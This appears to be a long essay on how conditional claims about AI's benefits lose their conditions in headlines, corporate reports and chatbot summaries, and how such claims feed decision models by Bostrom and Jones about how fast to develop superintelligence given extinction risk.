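At the November 2026 roadshow, Amodei predicted without any condition that major diseases will be "relics of the past", but he attached "if we do this right" to his sentence about an "age of miracles". Several editors chose the first sentence for their headlines. NDTV headed its report "Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years", and the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala used almost the same words. Financial Express quoted him directly in its headline, "Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past". None of these editors dropped a condition, because the sentence they used never had one. NDTV and Financial Express both quoted the conditional sentence further down, where a reader who stopped at the headline would miss it.

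Reporters often made Amodei's prediction more cautious when paraphrasing it. Financial Express and NDTV Profit both wrote that the diseases "could become" a thing of the past before quoting his "will be". Amar Ujala wrote that the diseases can be ended or controlled. In Chile, Guzmán wrote in the headline that AI "podría" (could) end cancer in ten years. But this softer wording does not convey the condition attached to the prediction.

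Coverage of Amodei's conditional sentence varied. In Kalinic's headline, Amodei promises an "Age of Miracles", and the "if" appears only in the article. Kalinic also removed "I think" from the disease prediction but kept the quotation marks. Amar Ujala replaced the condition with a claim that rapid progress in medical research is already leading humanity towards the age of miracles. Financial Express explained the condition more fully than Amodei's phrase does, saying that the companies have to take the risks seriously and earn people's trust.

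The reaction was to the sentence that the editors had picked. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister whom Guzmán quotes, accepted that AI can help to treat cancer and Alzheimer's but thought it impossible to cure them all in ten years. He didn't address whether the industry would "do this right".

Observer's headline *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans in 5 Years* (2025) omits the condition Amodei attached to his prediction. At Davos in January 2025, he said that biology and similar fields could advance by a century within "five or ten years", but only if "we really get this A.I. stuff right". He also said it was "not at all crazy" to think that 100 years of biology might double the human lifespan. The headline combines the two remarks and gives only the lower end of "five or ten", though the article itself quotes him accurately.

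Some bold headlines stay close to what the speaker said. Hindustan Times' *AI could end all diseases in the next 10 years* gives a longer extract from the *60 Minutes* interview with Demis Hassabis. He first said that "one day maybe we can cure all diseases with the help of AI". When the interviewer pressed him, he said that this was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". The headline dropped "or so" and changed "maybe" to "could", but the ten years were his own, and neither answer contained an "if".

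Editors can also choose to keep a condition. The headline *Sam Altman says AI could one day cure cancer* (Panchutantra, 2025) continues with "if computing power keeps pace". The article made the condition stronger than Altman's own. He had written that "maybe with 10GW of compute" AI could find a cure, which leaves open whether less would be enough, but the article reported that AI could do it "only if" computing capacity grows as he envisions.

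### Press releases and news

The best evidence on how often claims get stronger as people pass them on, and who strengthens them, comes from health research. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, together with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. They compared the press releases and news stories with the journal articles, looking for three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice to readers, stronger claims about cause and effect, and conclusions about people from research on animals or cells.

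The study used a seven-point scale for claims about cause and effect. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is near the bottom, "might increase cancer risk" is higher, "can increase" is higher still, and "increases" is at the top. The study calls the "might" level "conditional causal" and the top level "unconditionally causal". These labels could mislead a reader here, because the scale does not cover "if" clauses. Changing "might increase" to "increases" would count as exaggeration, but cutting "if you drink more than a bottle a day" would not affect the score.

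| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated, when the press release did | News that exaggerated, when the press release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the press release. Reporters added exaggeration of their own in 10 to 18 per cent of stories based on press releases that contained none. Because Sumner and colleagues compared documents after the fact, they can't rule out that some scientists made the same exaggerated claim separately to the press office and to reporters. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the comparison on material from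 2014 and 2015 and again found that news was more likely to be exaggerated when the press release was.

The roadshow fits this pattern because the "will" in the headlines came from Amodei. If the findings carry over to AI companies, a company's own wording probably matters more than the changes reporters make to it. The findings may well not carry over, since a university press office describes a finished study and a chief executive is predicting the future.

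The 2014 study gives little support to speakers who defend the bare claim on the ground that nobody would report the careful one. About 57 per cent of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, against 50 per cent of the others, and the gaps for advice and for animal research were also about seven points. These gaps could easily be due to chance, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for exaggeration. Caveats didn't seem to put reporters off either. Press releases with a caveat about cause and effect were picked up 69 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for those without, but few press releases had one. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), by the same group, examined press releases from journals and again found no sign that caveats reduce coverage.

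Press officers can also change their habits. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) give their main result in their title, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*. They were right to write "following", because a before-and-after comparison can't show that the academic study caused the improvement.

### How a figure about emissions lost its condition

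Google and others have often repeated a claim that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10 per cent. The original claim included an explicit condition that was lost in later versions.

The figure comes from *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*, a 2021 article by Degot, Duranton and colleagues at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They wrote that "in our experience with clients" AI can reduce emissions by 5 to 10 per cent. They applied those percentages to the world total of about 53 gigatonnes a year and got a reduction of 2.6 to 5.3 gigatonnes "if AI were applied to all emissions". That condition is demanding because it covers every factory, farm and vehicle on Earth.

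The article describes two clients, and neither reached the range of 5 to 10 per cent. A steelmaker had cut its emissions by 3 per cent and an oil and gas company by 1 to 1.5 per cent. Degot and colleagues explained that the steelmaker had already made a lot of progress before it adopted AI. They calculated that the industry as a whole could achieve 5 to 10 per cent, but didn't say how.

BCG gave no date for the global figure. The same passage mentions 2030 only for the target of halving the world's emissions and for an estimate of AI's financial value. The Italian site FIRSTonline added the date in its headline, *Artificial Intelligence can reduce CO2 by 10% by 2030*. The headline also gave only the top of the range and left the condition, "if companies use AI correctly", to the article's text. The writer took the gigatonnes to be the total saving up to 2030, although BCG had calculated them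 from a single year's emissions.

BCG still stated its condition in 2022. It wrote in an article carried by SwissCognitive (2022) that AI can help cut 5 to 10 per cent of "an organization's carbon footprint", or 2.6 to 5.3 gigatonnes "if scaled globally". This version shows most clearly that the percentage describes a single organisation and that the global figure is extrapolated from it.

*Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, 2023), a joint report by BCG and Google, cited the 2021 article and gave the figure as 5 to 10 per cent of global emissions by 2030. It kept the condition in the phrase "by scaling currently proven applications and technology". A few pages later, it said that meeting this condition would require all organisations to "fully embrace AI as an essential enabler of their climate actions".

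Google announced the report on 20 November 2023 in a blog post with the same title. Matias and Brandt (2023), two Google executives, wrote in the post that the report "shows that AI has the potential to help mitigate 5-10%" of global emissions by 2030. They left out the phrase about scaling and presented BCG's estimate as something the report "shows". A month later, Brandt and Rich Lesser of BCG restored the phrase in an opinion piece in Fortune (2023).

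By April 2025 the condition was missing again. In Google's *The AI Opportunity for Europe’s Climate Goals*, a set of policy proposals for the European Union, the sentence giving the figure attributes it to "studies" in the plural and includes no condition about adoption. The blog post that introduced the proposals, Kroeber-Riel's *The AI opportunity for Europe’s climate goals* (2025), changed "studies estimate" to "studies show". The audience was now EU policymakers, who had more use for the condition than most readers because policy can affect adoption.

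News sites changed the claim further. ESG News' *Google Releases AI Policy Roadmap to Help EU Achieve Climate Neutrality* turned "could help mitigate 5–10%" into "can mitigate up to 10%". heise online's *Climate neutrality in the EU* credited the saving to generative AI, which produces text and images, although BCG's examples were a system that controls steelmaking and one that predicts when machinery will fail. Kroeber-Riel's next clause, about the economic value of generative AI, may have misled the reporter.

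Even a hostile reporter can make a claim stronger than it was. PC Gamer's *Google's dumb AI answers increased its greenhouse gas emissions by nearly 50%* mocked Google for claiming that AI "will help solve" its own emissions problem by 2030. The article then quotes Google as saying only that AI "has the potential to help".

Google's qualifiers appeared much more consistently than BCG's condition. Nearly all of Google's versions include "could", "potential" and "help", but only some include the requirement that everyone adopt the technology. Similarly, reporters covering the roadshow added "could" and often left the "if" until later. Perhaps writers feel that one sign of caution is enough.

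How much the missing condition matters here depends on whether organisations are adopting the technology. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made its own estimate for its 2025 report *Energy and AI*. The IEA's *AI and climate change* gives a saving of 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 if existing AI applications are widely adopted. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency as putting this at around 5 per cent of energy-related emissions. In tonnes, the saving is about half the low end of BCG's range and a quarter of the high end, and it is for a year five years later, although the two estimates don't cover the same gases or activities.

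The IEA then says that "there is currently no momentum" that could ensure widespread adoption. The obstacles it lists include poor access to data, missing skills and digital infrastructure, and regulation. It warns that without the right conditions, the total effect "could be marginal" even in 2035. Some savings might also be cancelled out, for instance if people switched from public transport to self-driving cars. A reader who knows only the 5 per cent figure would expect a sizeable cut in emissions, without knowing that the agency doesn't think the world is on course to achieve it. The estimate in the IEA's 2026 update is also conditional. According to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, existing applications could save about 3 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035 "if deployment scales up".

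Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, traced Google's figure back to the BCG article and called the evidence seemingly anecdotal. Campaign groups commissioned his report, and it reads like campaign material, but anyone can check this finding against the BCG article. Of the 154 claims he examined about AI's benefits for the climate, only 26 per cent cited published academic research, and 36 per cent cited nothing. He mostly criticised the claims for their evidence and for which kind of AI they referred to, and did not count how many had lost a condition. Euronews (2026), reporting his findings, described Google's claim as depending on whether "the technology scales", which restored a condition that Google had sometimes left out. According to National Herald's *Report questions Big Tech claims that AI can help fight climate change*, a Google spokesperson replied that the company's estimates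 of emissions reductions rest on scientific methods and transparent reporting.

Two months later, Google executives Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* that AI will do the environment far more good than harm if people develop and use it "responsibly and collaboratively", and added that success is not guaranteed. Their headline figure is a 2025 academic estimate that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 gigatonnes a year by 2035 in three sectors. That estimate is also conditional. Scientific American's *AI Could Be Harnessed to Cut More Emissions Than It Creates* states in its first sentence that the saving comes if people harness AI in ways that improve transport, energy and food production. Where Vahdat and colleagues give the figure, they reduce this condition to "the use of AI".

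### Summaries by chatbots

People increasingly ask chatbots to summarise documents. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested how this affects the scope of claims. Ten language models summarised 200 abstracts from science and medical journals, and several of them also summarised 100 full articles, producing 4,900 summaries in all.

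A summary can broaden a finding in at least three ways. It can replace a quantity with a generic statement about a whole category, move a result from the past tense to the present, or turn a description into advice. Suppose a study reports that an AI tool "found tumours earlier in 28 of 40 clinics". The summary "AI tools find tumours earlier" drops the numbers and changes the tense, while "clinics should use AI tools" turns the finding into advice.

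Across all the models, the odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion of this kind were about twice those for the original abstract. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained one, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When ChatGPT-4o was told to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. The same instruction also increased the odds of a broad conclusion across the models as a group.

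Six of the ten models broadened conclusions significantly more often than the abstracts did, and LLaMA 3.3 70B was the worst. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models showed no significant difference from the abstracts. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee finished collecting data in March 2025, so they did not test the models that people use in late 2026. When they turned the randomness setting down to zero, the odds of a broad conclusion fell by 76 per cent, but ordinary chatbot users usually can't change that setting.

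Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' article summaries with ones that experts had written for a medical digest, *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. But these experts were specialists writing for doctors, and the news stories in the 2014 press-release study suggest that general reporters would have done worse.

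Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the broader conclusions went beyond the source, not whether they were wrong. They also did not look at conditions, so a summary that cut "if it is built safely" from a sentence would have passed their test unless it also broadened the claim in one of the three ways. A model that drops "in 28 of 40 clinics" would probably sometimes drop an "if" as well, since both limit how far a claim reaches, but their experiment doesn't show this.

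### What readers make of a qualifier

Readers often notice a qualifier when it reaches them. In four experiments reported in *How Readers Understand Causal and Correlational Expressions Used in News Headlines* (Adams and colleagues, 2017), people rated or ranked headlines by how strongly each implied that one thing causes another. They put direct statements such as "makes" and "increases" highest, "can" statements next, and "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with" lowest.

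A reporter who changes "will be" to "could become" may well weaken the claim in readers' minds. But readers did not consistently distinguish between the expressions in the bottom group, even though "might cause" is a tentative claim about causes and "associated with" isn't a claim about causes at all. They seem to have noticed how weak a statement was, but not in what way it was weak. Readers could misread a condition in the same way. Someone who hears "if we do this right" as just another "maybe" will be suitably doubtful about the cures, but won't think to ask what doing it right involves.

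Readers can overlook the words "up to". In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, the American agency that polices advertising, published a study it had commissioned from Manoj Hastak and Dennis Murphy. They showed consumers an advertisement for replacement windows that promised savings on energy bills. Some saw "up to" in front of the percentage and others saw the percentage alone. The two groups formed much the same impression, and many who saw "up to" thought buyers could expect the full saving. A reader of ESG News might likewise remember "up to 10%" of global emissions as 10 per cent.

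Food labels pose a similar problem. American manufacturers may print some weakly supported health claims if they add a disclaimer about how weak the evidence is. Brenda Derby and Alan Levy tested such disclaimers for the Food and Drug Administration in 2005 and found that shoppers had trouble telling from the words alone how strong the evidence was. These disclaimers are more like the prospectus than the roadshow, because readers have to combine a separate statement with the claim.

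None of these three studies tested an "if" clause. A condition might work better than "up to" because it gives readers something definite to think about, or worse because "if we do this right" sounds like a formality. Readers who see "up to 10%" have to lower a number, while those who see "if every company adopts it" have to judge how likely that is.

### Supposing, imagining and forgetting

Judging a conditional claim by supposing that its condition holds, as the suppositional theory describes, may make people more confident that the condition will hold. Derek Koehler reviewed experiments on this effect in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and concluded that people who explain or imagine how something could be true become more confident that it is true. In a well-known 1976 experiment, people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning that year's presidential election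 thought his victory more likely than did people who imagined Gerald Ford winning.

Koehler argues that when people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true, they interpret the evidence in light of it and look less hard for alternatives. Afterward, their views don't fully return to what they were before. If this explanation is right, thinking through an alternative should weaken the effect, and experiments have found that it does.

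His review comes closer to "if" clauses than anything else in this literature, because it is about supposing. A listener who imagines an age of miracles may become more confident that it is coming, and one who supposes that AI is safe may become more confident that it will be. Either change would raise the probability she gives to the cures, even if the speaker stated the condition clearly. But the experiments mostly asked people to imagine or explain a specific outcome, often at some length. Reading a conditional sentence in a news story takes a second or two and may not affect the reader's confidence at all.

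A listener may also forget the condition. In the earlier example, the listener who doubted that developers would build AI safely gave the cure a probability of 0.5 if they did and 0.185 overall. If she later remembers the 0.5 but forgets what it depended on, her confidence has nearly tripled without any new evidence. The error is smaller for listeners who thought the condition more likely to be met. One who put the chance of safe AI at 0.8 would move only from 0.41 to 0.5.

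Psychologists have studied a related kind of forgetting, called the sleeper effect, since the 1940s. People hear a persuasive message together with a reason to discount it, such as news that the source is unreliable. The message persuades them little at first but more some weeks later, apparently because they remember it while its link to the reason for doubt weakens.

The effect doesn't always appear. In a meta-analysis of the available experiments, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) found that persuasion grew over time mainly when both the arguments and the reason for doubt had made a strong impression at the start. It also grew more when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for doubt came after the message. A casual reader of a headline meets few of these requirements, fewer than an investor who studies a confident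 video and later works through 93 pages of risk factors.

The sleeper effect is better evidence about separate disclaimers than about "if" clauses, though. A condition like Amodei's "if we do this right" is not quite a reason for doubt, because it doesn't imply that he is untrustworthy. It is also part of the sentence it limits, so it may be harder to separate from the claim than a warning about the source would be.

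Other evidence suggests that caution can reach the audience. *Caveats in Science-Based News Stories Communicate Caution Without Lowering Interest* (Bott et al., 2019) tested news articles with and without caveats, such as a remark that more research was needed. Readers registered the caution and were no less interested in the story. Reporters don't avoid press releases with caveats either, which weakens the usual excuse that qualifications put people off. These findings don't show whether readers still remember a caveat a month later, and a caveat about uncertain results differs from a condition that somebody has to meet.

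None of these experiments used a promise about AI, but a direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show some people "AI will cure most diseases", others "AI could cure most diseases" and the rest "if AI is built safely, it will cure most diseases", then ask everyone how likely the cures are, on the same day and again a few weeks later. They would also need to ask how likely people think it is that AI will be built safely, because someone who rates the cures as likely may have forgotten the condition or may remember it and expect developers to meet it.

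## Benefit claims in arguments about how fast to build AI

People who oppose slowing AI down often use the promise of cures as a premise. Their argument from delay goes like this:

1. AI will save many lives.
2. Each year of delay postpones this by a year.
3. So slowing AI down costs lives.

Marc Andreessen made a fierce version of the argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that slowing AI will cause deaths, and he called those deaths a form of murder. He made his claim that AI can save lives conditional on people letting it do so. A reader who thinks this is the only condition has no reason to slow down, because holding AI back would be the only way to lose the benefit.

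A more careful argument for building AI quickly starts from the number of people who die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts it at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Sufficiently advanced medicine might prevent most of these deaths, and AI systems that can do the work of human scientists might produce that medicine decades sooner. Some people, including some with dying relatives, accept all of this and still want AI to slow down. They agree that people would die because of a delay, but think haste could kill more because it might lead to a catastrophe that kills everyone.

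Restoring the condition changes the first premise to "if developers build AI safely, it will save many lives". The conclusion no longer follows, because a delay could make developers more likely to meet the condition. Whether slowing down leads to more deaths now depends on how much the extra time improves safety.

A rough calculation shows how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save lives overall. Suppose that unsafe AI would kill everyone and that safe AI would end all deaths at once, which is the assumption most favourable to the argument against delay. With about 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. In a year's delay, 62 million people would die, so the delay saves lives overall if it lowers the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. Cutting the risk from 10 per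 cent to 9 would be enough, but cutting it to 9.5 would not. If safe AI would prevent only half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by just under 0.4 points.

The second premise is also doubtful. Slowing the most capable general models by a year wouldn't necessarily delay every cure by a year, since drug companies could keep using narrower tools. A slower pace might even bring the cures sooner, if it prevents an accident that would have led governments to shut the industry down. Rao (2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" for the idea that caution can speed progress, in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

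### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky heart surgery. The operation might kill the patient, but the patient will die of the disease without it. He considers only people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have on average 40 years left to live. If it goes well, he assumes, rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

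(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk x below about 97 per cent, but the limit depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If successful AI gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

The model also assumes that AI will deliver the medicine if it doesn't kill everyone. If there were only a one in ten chance of the medicine in that case, and people otherwise still had 40 years to live, the highest acceptable risk would be about 77 per cent. With a one in a hundred chance, it would be about 25 per cent. The acceptable risk stays startlingly high even when the cures are unlikely, because 1,400 years of life is such a large benefit.

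Bostrom then lets people wait. In his second model, m₀ is the yearly death rate before AI (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Put simply, waiting pays for as long as the risk falls each year by more than roughly the share of people who die in that year.

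The delays below come from the version Bostrom posted online. The last column follows from his formula and shows how low the risk must be before launching becomes the best choice.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Launch once the risk is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
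| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

Each yearly fall is a proportion of the remaining risk, so a 10 per cent fall takes a risk of 50 per cent to 45 per cent. When safety research is slow, waiting achieves little and people should accept a very high risk. When it is fast, a short wait makes AI much safer. The longest delays are justified when research moves at a speed between these two. A listener therefore needs an opinion about how quickly researchers are making AI safer before concluding "wait" from "AI is dangerous", or "hurry" from "AI will cure disease".

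The model overstates the harm of a short wait, though. It assumes everyone has a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, because that gives an average of 40 more years of life. But the 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population, since most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die much later. At 0.75 per cent, the best delay for a risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year grows from eight months to about 11 years. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the right delay is somewhat shorter but still measured in years.

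Bostrom's answers also change with what people value and what they expect life after AI to be like. With a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, people should launch at once if they value all future years equally, but wait 29 years if they discount the future at 3 per cent a year. If they also expect life after AI to be twice as good, they should again launch at once, and if each extra year of life is worth a little less to them than the one before, they should wait about four years.

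He thinks that safety research will go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the research. In a more elaborate model, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy, and he warns in his online introduction that it leaves out other important factors. In the comments there, a user posting as Bostrom, apparently Bostrom himself, said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. Readers have described the argument with fewer reservations. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, summarised it in his newsletter *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for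 it", though he added below the heading that a pause might make sense near the end. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström also took the paper as a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent.

### Jones on growth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for economic growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of ending humanity. He says he made up the risk figure for illustration.

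How long people should keep using the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to those who are already well off, which economists often measure with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, but when γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, and they should stop using the AI when it reaches the ratio of growth to risk, which is 10 in this example.

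With γ at 1, they should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57 per cent and the accumulated risk is 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the ratio is 5, already below 6, so they should never start.

In Jones's second model, people face the extinction risk once, when they adopt the AI. He then adds a medical benefit by assuming that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

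| γ | AI brings 10% growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9 per cent only to 7.1. Longer life makes far more difference than wealth because, in Jones's phrase, it is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. When people risk their lives to gain more life, the gain isn't limited by how much money can improve their lives.

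So the promise of medical benefits can decide whether someone should accept AI. Someone with γ at 2 who puts the extinction risk at 10 per cent should refuse an AI that brings only growth and accept one that also halves the death rate. But the 29 per cent limit assumes that AI is certain to halve the death rate if humanity survives. If the chance is only even, Jones's numbers imply a limit of about 19 per cent. If it is one in ten, the limit is about 8 per cent and the same person should refuse, so the decision can depend on whether AI will halve the death rate or only might.

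Jones acknowledged that he left out the possibility that people could make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. He later found an error in his code, and the corrected version shows that pausing is best in some cases. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already built a model in which waiting reduces the risk from AI but exposes people to other dangers. He was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent, and he warned that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk.

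### Counting future generations

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. As he now summarises it, even very long delays in developing technology can be best on that view if they lower existential risk, the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

To see why, suppose that people could flourish for a billion years once they have the technology. A delay of a million years would lose 0.1 per cent of that, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain about 1 per cent. That reduction in risk is therefore worth a delay of up to about ten million years. The people who die while waiting still count, but they are very few compared with all who could live afterwards. On the person-affecting view, however, those who die while waiting lose everything AI might have given them, and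 nobody gains from the birth of others later.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations can raise the acceptable risk from AI as well as lower it. When he does this and assumes infinite consumption with γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7 per cent to 3 if AI doesn't lengthen lives. It rises from 30 per cent to 91 if AI halves the death rate, because the large benefit of longer lives then extends to all future generations.

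Jones and the younger Bostrom differ because they make different assumptions about what happens if people don't build AI now. In Jones's model, people never build it, so every later generation misses out on longer lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, they get the technology later and lose only the time they spent waiting.

### Is it "now or never"?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They think the choice is between rushing, which would kill everyone, and taking the time to do the job properly. They concede that delay would lead to deaths "if it weren't for the fact that superintelligence kills exactly the same people".

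The objection works against Bostrom's first model and against Jones, but not against Bostrom's second model, which is about how long to wait. The second model might even support Yudkowsky and Soares, who regard disaster as almost certain. At a starting risk of 99 per cent, the best delay in the model is about 16 years if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, and 58 years if it falls by 0.1 per cent a year. If the risk doesn't fall at all, the best choice is never to launch. Much of their disagreement with people who want to hurry is about the size of the risk. They acknowledge this when they call the gamble madness only for someone who accepts that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

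They also offer the sick other reasons for hope. Medical research can continue without superintelligence, narrow AI tools can speed it up, and people who die in the meantime can have their brains preserved until doctors learn how to revive them. The suggestion about narrow AI is the strongest of these because it is a direct objection to the second premise of the argument from delay. Brain preservation is much weaker because it, too, promises a cure only on a very large condition, that doctors learn to revive people this way, which nobody has ever done.

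Bostrom's reasoning would also favour patience if narrow AI greatly reduced deaths. He imagines people becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years and run less risk of dying than they would in ten years at today's rates. But he thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. He also doesn't expect AI just short of superintelligence to reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through trials and then reach people around the world.

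Those who want to move fast can reply that delay might not make AI safer. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Developers might carry on in secret, or in countries that cooperate less. An exemption for national security might push the work into the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Or a pause that people accepted as temporary might never end, in which case "now or never" would have been close to the truth. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes. He thinks a leading company could avoid many of them by using some of its lead for extra safety work, though he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

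Delay would also harm some groups more than others. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour launching earlier. This assumes that the benefits would reach them, but a poor patient who can't get existing hepatitis C drugs has little reason to risk her life for new drugs that she may not be able to get either.

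Yudkowsky and Soares reply that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a chance of a cure. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to speak for patients. But nobody has asked patients whether they would accept a delay either, so the objection doesn't settle how fast to build AI.

### Amodei on both sides

Amodei (September 2026) cited AI's benefits in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for slowing down. He wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", but he added a condition: "carefully wielded", AI could be the latest in a long line of technological miracles. He argued against stopping because "not building the technology deprives humanity" of these benefits. But he also wrote that building it too fast is reckless, and he concluded that companies must slow the pace at which they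 improve their models.

He did not always hold this view. He writes that a pause made little sense when others proposed one in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He compares studying the dangers of that period's weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and says researchers can learn far more from current models. He believes that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and developers used that time to advance safety, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

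The argument from delay is missing a claim about how much safer a given delay would make AI. By the rough calculation above, a two-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about one and a half percentage points to save lives on balance, counting only people alive now. Amodei's colleague Evan Hubinger puts that risk at 10 per cent or more. If slowing down would "greatly reduce" a risk that large, it would save lives even by this measure. If the risk is already below 1 per cent, two years would be too long by the same measure. Amodei was writing about several kinds of serious harm, not only extinction, and a slower pace might prevent those as well. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wants to use the time for better-run operations, alignment (making models behave as intended), understanding how models work inside, and testing.

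Two months later, Amodei said in a video that heart disease, Alzheimer's and cancer could become relics of the past in five, ten or fifteen years, and that "we're going to try to do it as fast as we can". The critic Émile Torres (2026) transcribed the video in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap*.

Taken literally, this contradicts the September essay only if curing disease as fast as possible requires improving AI as fast as possible. In principle it doesn't, because a company could hold back its next model and put all its resources into using the current one for medicine. But Amodei expects the great medical advances to come from much more capable systems, so slowing AI development would probably slow the cures too. A delay of a year or two could still fit within his range of five to fifteen years.

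Read charitably, "as fast as we can" means as fast as safety allows. The two statements then agree, but only because the listener has supplied that condition. Someone who knows only the video has no reason to supply it, so to them the remark sounds like support for the argument from delay.

Amodei again rejected the idea that the risk is a roll of the dice in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, because the size of the risk depends on what people choose to do. This is a good objection to models like Jones's, in which the risk never changes. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but only asserts it.

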